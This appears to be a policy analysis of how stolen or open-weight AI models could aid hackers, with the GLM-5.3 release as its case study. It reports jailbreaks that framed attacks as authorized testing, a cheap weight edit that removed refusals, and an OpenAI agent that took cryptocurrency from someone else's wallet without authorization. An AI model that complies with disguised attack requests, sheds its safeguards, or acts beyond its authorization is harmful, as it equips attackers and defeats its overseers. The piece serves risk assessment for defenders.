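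Counts of published fixes can't settle the question. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's AI with all 167 security fixes in one version of Firefox, about twice OpenAI's own count. Mozilla has also begun to publish a separate notice for each memory bug its own staff find, instead of grouping many together, so the number of notices would have gone up even if the number of bugs had not.

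The Linux kernel shows the least sign of running out of flaws to find. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run that found the 948 exploitable flaws in the table and wrote a patch for each, although duplicate reports in the spring might have suggested that AI tools had already found most of what they could. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), OpenAI had sent kernel developers 304 critical findings with suggested fixes. Many of the other flaws may therefore still be unpatched.

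The threat from a thief with an older copy depends on how many of the 948 flaws that copy could find. GPT-5.6 Sol's 166 exploits suggest that an older model could use perhaps a sixth of them. To protect users from a thief with GPT-5.6 Sol, kernel developers would have to fix those flaws first, but a newer model's list doesn't separate them from the others. Developers could identify them by running the older model again.

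### What the thief can do to an old copy

The stolen copy gets no updates from its developer, but the thief can still get better results from it, for example by using more tokens on each attempt. Lyptus Research, which measures how long a hacking task AI models can complete, gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million. The length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the best models' task length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, going from 3.1 to 10.5 hours takes about ten months. A thief who used five times as many tokens could make up for about ten months of progress in newer models, provided that the defenders didn't raise their own token budgets. A thief with ten targets can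 afford the extra tokens more easily than defenders with 1,000 programs.

Attackers can't always match a newer model by spending more money on running a stolen older one. Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, in three of ten attempts, while every earlier model failed all ten.

Aisle's results on Curl, and those of Lee and colleagues on compiled Windows programs, suggest that a better harness can also close much of the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one. Mozilla's experience suggests that switching a harness to a newer model takes little effort, so a thief could build one for the stolen copy and later use it with a better free model.

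The thief can also train the copy further. OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber this way from GPT-6 Astra, and the success rate on web applications without source code rose from 32% to 40.3%. Some of that gain may come from fewer refusals, and a thief would remove refusals anyway. A thief has less data and fewer experts than OpenAI, but hacking is convenient to train because a computer can check whether an exploit worked. The thief could also train the copy on a newer model's answers, which is called distillation, and gain some of that model's skill without another theft.

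These methods keep the copy useful for longer, but defenders can use most of them too. The developer can train its newest model for security work, and software makers can improve their harnesses. The thief gains on the defenders only by putting more money or skill into attacking a target than they put into protecting it, which is most likely with neglected software.

### New code gives an old copy new bugs

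A thief can keep finding bugs with the same old copy by searching each new version of a program. The copy would run out of bugs to find if programmers stopped changing their software, but they add code every week, and AI helps them write it faster. Even if AI-written code has no more flaws per line than human-written code, more lines per month mean more flaws per month.

A newer model also helps defenders most with new code, because they can search it before the thief sees it. Suppose each weekly version of a browser adds ten bugs, and the stolen model has a 1% chance of finding each one per run. If the browser's makers do 100 runs with that same model before release, about 3.7 of the ten bugs remain in the release. If they use a newer model that is three times as likely to find each bug per run, about 0.5 remain. Over 52 versions, the newer model reduces the number of new bugs left for the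 thief from about 190 to 25.

In May, Mozilla planned to have its system check each change as programmers submitted it, and expected this to work at least as well as searching whole files. Open-source projects can benefit less from this because their new code is often public as soon as a programmer submits it. A thief who watches the project could start searching the same day as the volunteers.

Defenders can also change a program's design so that attackers can no longer use a whole kind of bug. Mozilla once received several reports of attacks that escaped the sandbox in a similar way, and it changed the design to block them all instead of fixing each one. Its engineers later saw AI models try that route many times and fail. Such a change also protects against bugs that nobody has found yet, in old code and new, so defenders benefit even if their model is no better than the thief's.

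### How long a stolen version stays ahead

A stolen copy also loses value once open-weight models become as good, because anyone can then download a model that matches the thief's. The capability lag, the number of months by which open-weight models trail the best closed ones, gives an estimate of how long this takes.

AISI measured the lag in July 2026 by matching each open model to the closed model that performed most like it and comparing their release dates. It tested the models on its simulated networks and on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately, using a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together.

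| Test | Open-weight model | Most similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, combined tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

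AISI estimated that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months using 291 tasks. Epoch AI's estimate for hacking, from late 2026, is six to seven months. Its average for general AI ability since January 2026 is four months, so open models may be further behind in hacking than in other skills.

AISI may have overestimated how far open models lag behind closed ones, because it didn't try hard to get the best out of the open models. It put less trust in its results from the simulated networks because it has only a few of them, and they have no defenders trying to stop the attack. A lag measured on one pair of models also may not apply to the next pair. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February, but in July it still scored only 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. AISI warned that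 its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that closed models had made in April.

All of these figures also start from the day a closed model came out. A developer's own staff may have used it for months before that, so a thief who copies an unreleased model would stay ahead of free models for longer.

The lag between the best models and free ones limits how far a thief can fall behind. If the lag is six months, a thief whose copy is two years old will use a free model that is six months behind the best. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of hacking task the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that the defenders' best model can handle tasks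 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the thief's model can. That advantage is useful, but it doesn't grow as the stolen copy gets older.

Another theft resets the thief's lag to zero. Suppose a developer releases a better model every three months, free models are six months behind, and the thief copies one model a year on the day it comes out. The thief is level with the defenders for three months, three months behind for the next three, and six months behind for the rest of the year. The thief's average lag is 3.75 months, compared with six for an attacker who uses only free models. If the thief steals every six months, the average falls to 1.5 months.

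Banerjee's suggestion that attackers might get only one chance assumes that the developer notices the theft. A thief with lasting access to the developer's network could take each model as soon as its training ended, before any outside defender had used it. The defenders would then never have a newer model than the thief.

### Where the advantage lasts

The defenders' advantage lasts longest in software that rarely changes. If a phone company pays for a thorough search of the picture program with both the model that was stolen and a newer one, and the volunteers fix every bug found, the stolen copy becomes nearly useless against the updated program. It stays that way without further spending, because the fixed bugs are no longer there to find. A thief who later steals a better model could find more bugs, but only ones that the earlier searches missed.

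Browser makers have to keep renewing their advantage over the thief, because they add bugs every week and within about half a year free models catch up with whatever model they used. If they stopped searching, the thief would soon start finding bugs again with the old copy. They can stay ahead only if they keep getting better models than the thief has, search new code before it ships, and deliver the fixes quickly. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's repairs in the spring of 2026. Few software makers could manage that even once, let alone with every new model.

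The hospital's own program for moving patient records may not benefit from newer models. It rarely changes, so one thorough search for bugs could protect it for years, but someone would have to pay for the search and write the fixes. Until then, attackers can find its bugs even with a very old stolen copy of the model.

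## GLM-5.3: a test with a model anyone could download

In late August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.3. The model was nearly as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview, which Glasswing's partners had used since April, and any attacker with enough chips could then run it. This is the closest the public has come to seeing what happens when attackers and defenders have equally good models, although GLM-5.3 came from a different company than Mythos Preview and wasn't stolen.

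### Two weeks' notice

Z.ai began offering GLM-5.3 through its own service on August 14. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, while giving selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had the model practice finding vulnerabilities during training, and said these skills grew faster than it expected. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which uses known vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.

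Two weeks is a short head start. If defenders halve the number of findable bugs every three months, they remove only about 10% of them in two weeks.

Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, according to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. The company had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Critics replied that such protections are harder to enforce once anyone can download and alter the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary, unlike the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art.

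### How close it came to Mythos Preview

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its skill at building exploits. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into parts of an exploit and then join those parts into a complete attack. In September, Fasano and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported how well GLM-5.3 could do the same.

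They used ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and an internal test on open-source projects, in which the model had to take control of what a program does. The table gives the results reported by Antipov (2026) in *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия*.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | 56 | About none |
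| Anthropic's internal test, runs that took full control | 4% | 6% | None |

The difference on ExploitBench could easily be luck. If the attempts were independent, the results would be consistent with Mythos Preview succeeding anywhere from 6 percentage points more often than GLM-5.3 to 3 points less often. The real uncertainty is larger, because the benchmark has only 41 flaws and each model must have tried the same ones many times. According to the model's description page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own ExploitBench score pools whatever the model achieved over three versions of each task, while Anthropic counted only full exploits.

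GLM-5.2 had almost never produced a working exploit, although Z.ai says both versions use the same base model. The improvement came from further training, with new practice environments and longer tasks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16 (CAISI, 2026), only two months before GLM-5.3. A thief might therefore make a stolen copy much more dangerous by training it further.

CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. It found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking, about four months behind the best American models. That gap is at the short end of the four to seven months AISI had measured for earlier open models. It also fits Anthropic's result, since Mythos Preview came out four months before GLM-5.3. The agreement is useful because Anthropic sells closed models and so benefits if open ones seem dangerous. Antipov adds that CAISI tested the American models without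 their safeguards, and that some of the best are available only to selected users. An ordinary customer might therefore have found GLM-5.3 more useful for hacking than anything an American company would sell them.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach other machines on the network, and it repaired its own tools when they failed.

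The evidence that GLM-5.3 is good at finding unknown flaws is weaker. In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. The model's memory of the code from its training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code may notice a planted change, but that memory would not help it find a mistake that was already in the original. The test may overstate how many zero-days the model would find.

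The security company Semgrep ran a test of finding flaws in code, with these results:

| Model | Share of the flaws it found | Share of its reports that were correct | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 13.9% | 81.6% | $0.15 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.0% | 82.6% | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.3% | 68.0% | $1.04 |

Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* emphasizes the price. But GLM-5.3 found slightly fewer flaws than the version before it, so the training that made it much better at building exploits seems to have done little to help it find flaws, at least on this test. In the formula, its pᵢ may be well below that of Mythos Preview, even though the two models are almost equally good at exploiting a known flaw.

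Other results are more impressive. The security company Aikido reported that GLM-5.3 found 25 of 32 known vulnerabilities in at least one of three runs. An Anthropic researcher gave the model a copy of a popular browser and let it search for a day. The model found several zero-days and combined them into a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker but did not name the browser.

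### The price of removing the safeguards

GLM-5.3 refused every direct order to attack a remote system in Anthropic's tests. When the researchers falsely described the attack as authorized testing, the model complied 64% of the time, and another simple trick raised this to 92%. Neither worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 never refused when Ament and colleagues used it to attack Firefox, though they had framed the task as a security exercise.

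Anthropic then altered the model's weights, after which it agreed to every malicious task and lost almost none of its skill. This took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost roughly $4,400. A thief would also have to remove the refusals from a stolen copy, and this result gives a rough idea of the cost. Retraining a larger model would cost more, and Claude's refusals might be harder to remove, but the cost would have to be thousands of times higher to strain an intelligence service's budget.

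### Why an attack on Chrome worked in one test and failed in another

Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. A month later, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI reported that the full GLM-5.3 failed to break into Chrome after they spent around $100,000. The two models had very different tasks, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

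| | Anthropic | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
| Flaws | The researcher supplied two known flaws | The model had to find flaws it could use |
| Target | Chrome with both flaws still open | The current release of Chrome |
| Cost of compute | $20.40 | About $100,000 |
| Result | A reliable attack after eight hours | No working attack |

Anthropic's researcher spent about 20 minutes picking two flaws that fit together, so the model only had to turn them into a working attack. Epoch AI's model had to pick out the useful flaws itself from published fixes, as it had with Firefox, and then get past Chrome's other defenses with whatever else it could find.

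The $20.40 is therefore what it costs to attack someone who hasn't updated Chrome, if the attacker already knows which flaws to use. It is little help in estimating the risk to someone with the current version. The hard part of attacking those users seems to be finding the flaws, although Epoch AI's failure doesn't prove that a better attempt would fail too.

A thief with a stolen frontier model may be better at this hard part. If the thief used it to find two suitable flaws in the current version of Chrome and kept them secret, the rest of the work could cost very little, and even a small free model might be able to do it.

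### Black October

About two months after the release, so many serious flaws and break-ins became public that some security experts called the month "Black October". *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described growing worries that hackers with AI could disable large parts of the internet.

The most serious disclosures were the PHP2Shell flaws. On October 21, CISA, the US agency that defends civilian government networks, said it had not yet seen anyone exploit them. Five days later, according to Lake's *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (2026), CISA added them to its list of flaws under active attack and gave federal agencies three days to fix their systems. International Business Times UK's *'Black October' Alert* (2026) reported that governments had issued security alerts. GitLab's critical flaw became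 public in the same weeks.

The label also covers events that had little to do with attackers. Lake's account includes human error and AI agents that acted without authorization. For example, an OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency of little real value from someone else's wallet to pay for a coding task. A count of the month's incidents would therefore be a poor measure of what an open-weight model had done.

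Security researchers found the PHP flaws with OpenAI's closed models, so even those flaws don't show what GLM-5.3 can do. They do show how defenders' own discoveries can put people at risk for a time. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old vulnerabilities easier to find and exploit while defense had not sped up. He thought this might be temporary, since AI could one day install urgent patches without interrupting a website.

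### Looking for attacks that used GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Criminals were using AI agents by then. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a group that had targeted an estimated 62 organizations. The agents helped to break in and steal data, with people approving their actions. Lake reports that another hacker used ARTEX, an AI tool designed for testing a network's defenses, from late September to early October. Neither case shows that GLM-5.3 gave attackers a new ability.

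The largest theft of the autumn has an even weaker connection to the model. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record (November 2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reported that the FBI held North Korean hackers responsible. According to Futurism's November report on Binance's own investigation, the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post (November 2026), in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that hijacking the tool was the only new step and that the others needed no AI. Only the timing suggests a link to GLM-5.3, which was released two months before the theft, and some of the preparation may have begun before the release.

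The lack of known attacks is better evidence against large, disruptive attacks than against small or hidden ones. If GLM-5.3 had let criminals shut down hospitals and power companies across several countries, people would have noticed, even if no one could identify the model. A modest rise in ordinary break-ins would be much harder to trace to GLM-5.3, because attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no records with its developer, and they had several models to choose from. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was due to become free to download by July 27, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Spying might not be noticed at all for months, and a spy who broke into a ministry's network in September might still be there undetected in December.

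So the evidence through early December counts against a sudden collapse of computer security. It can't rule out a less noticeable increase in attacks, and we can learn almost nothing about spying from it.

### Would an open Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, thought the calm first weeks showed that people had exaggerated the danger. He argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought security incidents would have clearly increased, but as an acceleration of the existing trend rather than a sudden jump in risk. He also thought those who feared open models had made a testable prediction that was going to fail.

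At the end of the month, after the PHP and GitLab disclosures, Lambert (2026) revisited the critics' April warnings in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said that if the model reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had expected attackers to get zero-days for essentially all software, and predicted "chaos". Anthropic had written that if such abilities spread to people who would not use them safely, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

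Lambert largely kept his view but said he was nervous about it and was no security expert. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software. He considered Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable than the other two, and noted that the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products. He also saw reason to stay calm because an exploit is only one step in an attack, and someone with a working exploit for Firefox still has to get victims to visit a malicious page.

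GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of what would have happened in April, because defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. In the program with 100 bugs, a five-month head start leaves about 31 open if defenders fix everything they find, while an accidental release in April would have left all 100 open. What happened after August might therefore show that the head start worked, rather than that defenders didn't need one.

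The strength of this objection depends on how many bugs defenders actually fixed. At the 12% rate on Anthropic's dashboard for open-source software, the same five months of searching would leave 92 of the 100 bugs open. Attackers in August would then have found this software in almost the same state as in April, and Lambert's comparison would be fairly good. The comparison is much worse for Firefox, which fixed hundreds of bugs in the spring.

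GLM-5.3 may also be a weaker test than its exploit scores suggest. Mowshowitz feared a huge supply of zero-days, which depends on finding flaws as well as exploiting them. If GLM-5.3 is worse at finding them, attackers have not yet had all the capabilities he feared. Wiblin's warning also covered hostile states, whose attacks are the least likely to become public.

The evidence also weakens predictions that disaster would soon follow the release of a model like this. An open-weight model did gain the skill that had worried Anthropic most, and Anthropic could remove its safeguards for $4,400. Two months later, Lambert had still found no sign that public infrastructure was going down. Anthropic's claim that the damage "could be severe" is too vague for a few months of evidence to count much against it.

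### What defenders got from the release

Lambert argued more broadly that open models provide balance between attack and defense. The release gave many defenders a better tool than they had. A supplier that could not join Glasswing could download GLM-5.3 and use it without filters that might block a legitimate test. Aikido used it to build Altar, a system that companies can run on their own machines instead of sending private source code to an outside service. At Semgrep's prices, finding a real flaw with GLM-5.3 costs about a seventh of what it costs with Opus 4.8. Fasano and colleagues agree that defenders can benefit, but think the weak safeguards make attackers significantly more capable.

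Defenders benefit from GLM-5.3 only if they use it. The hospital's booking supplier might search its code with the model within a week of the release. The hospital, with few security staff and no programmers to spare, might never use it. Criminals have an obvious incentive to start using it sooner.

### How a theft would differ

A theft would give the model to one attacker instead of all of them. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that models people can run privately could change many kinds of criminal work at once, with a few people managing teams of hacking agents. Most hospitals and small companies have more to fear from those criminals than from a foreign intelligence service, so a theft by a state that keeps the model to itself is less dangerous to them than a public release.

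The organizations that the state wants to attack are worse off. An intelligence service can spend months on one ministry, and it employs people to carry out the steps that Lambert thinks will hold many attackers back. It also has less to fear from a failed attempt than a criminal who could go to prison.

Defenders gain a new tool when a model's weights are published, but not when they are stolen. After 69 runs on the 100-bug program, a thief would have 50 bugs to use if the program's makers had no comparable model. If public weights let the makers search as much and they fixed everything they found, the thief would have only 25. Theft is therefore worse than public release for defenders to whom the developer hasn't given the model, but hardly different for those who already had it.

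With a public release, everyone also learns that the danger has changed. Defenders knew when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, so a hospital that followed the news could decide to install its updates faster. If nobody notices a theft, defenders have no reason to hurry, and the developer has no reason to give more of them access. The thief can then choose targets for months while defenders install updates on their usual schedules. This makes an undetected theft worse than a release of the same model, although defenders who already find and patch flaws as fast as they can would lose little from the lack of warning.

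A state can also keep a stock of bugs more easily after stealing a model than after a public release. Once a model is public, researchers and companies use it to search the same code, and many report what they find. Suppose a state has made 100 runs on the 100-bug program and found 63 bugs. If other people then make 200 runs with the same model and the program's makers fix every bug they report, the state is left with about eight. If the makers fix only 12% of the reported bugs, the state keeps about 57. After a theft, those other searches would happen only if defenders already had the model or one like it.

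However, a state that wants to keep its stock of bugs secret has to use them sparingly, because each attack gives someone a chance to notice it and repair the flaw. In ordinary times, this probably means fewer break-ins than a public release would cause. In a war or serious crisis, the state would have less reason to hold back and could use many of the bugs in a few days. Defenders would then have to repair dozens of flaws at once, with attackers already inside their networks. A public release makes this kind of surprise less likely, because criminals would already have used up some of the same bugs.

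The stolen model may also be better than any model the public can download. The first defenders got Mythos Preview more than four months before attackers got GLM-5.3. A state that copied an unreleased model could start using it before any outside defender had it, so they could not use it to make repairs first, as defenders did before August 2026. The state would have all the free models too.

If the developer discovered the theft and announced it, the situation would be more like a public release. Defenders would know to hurry, and the developer could let many more of them use the stolen version to search for bugs. Patching would still not be enough where the thief had already broken in, because an intruder can stay in a network after the bug that let them in is fixed.
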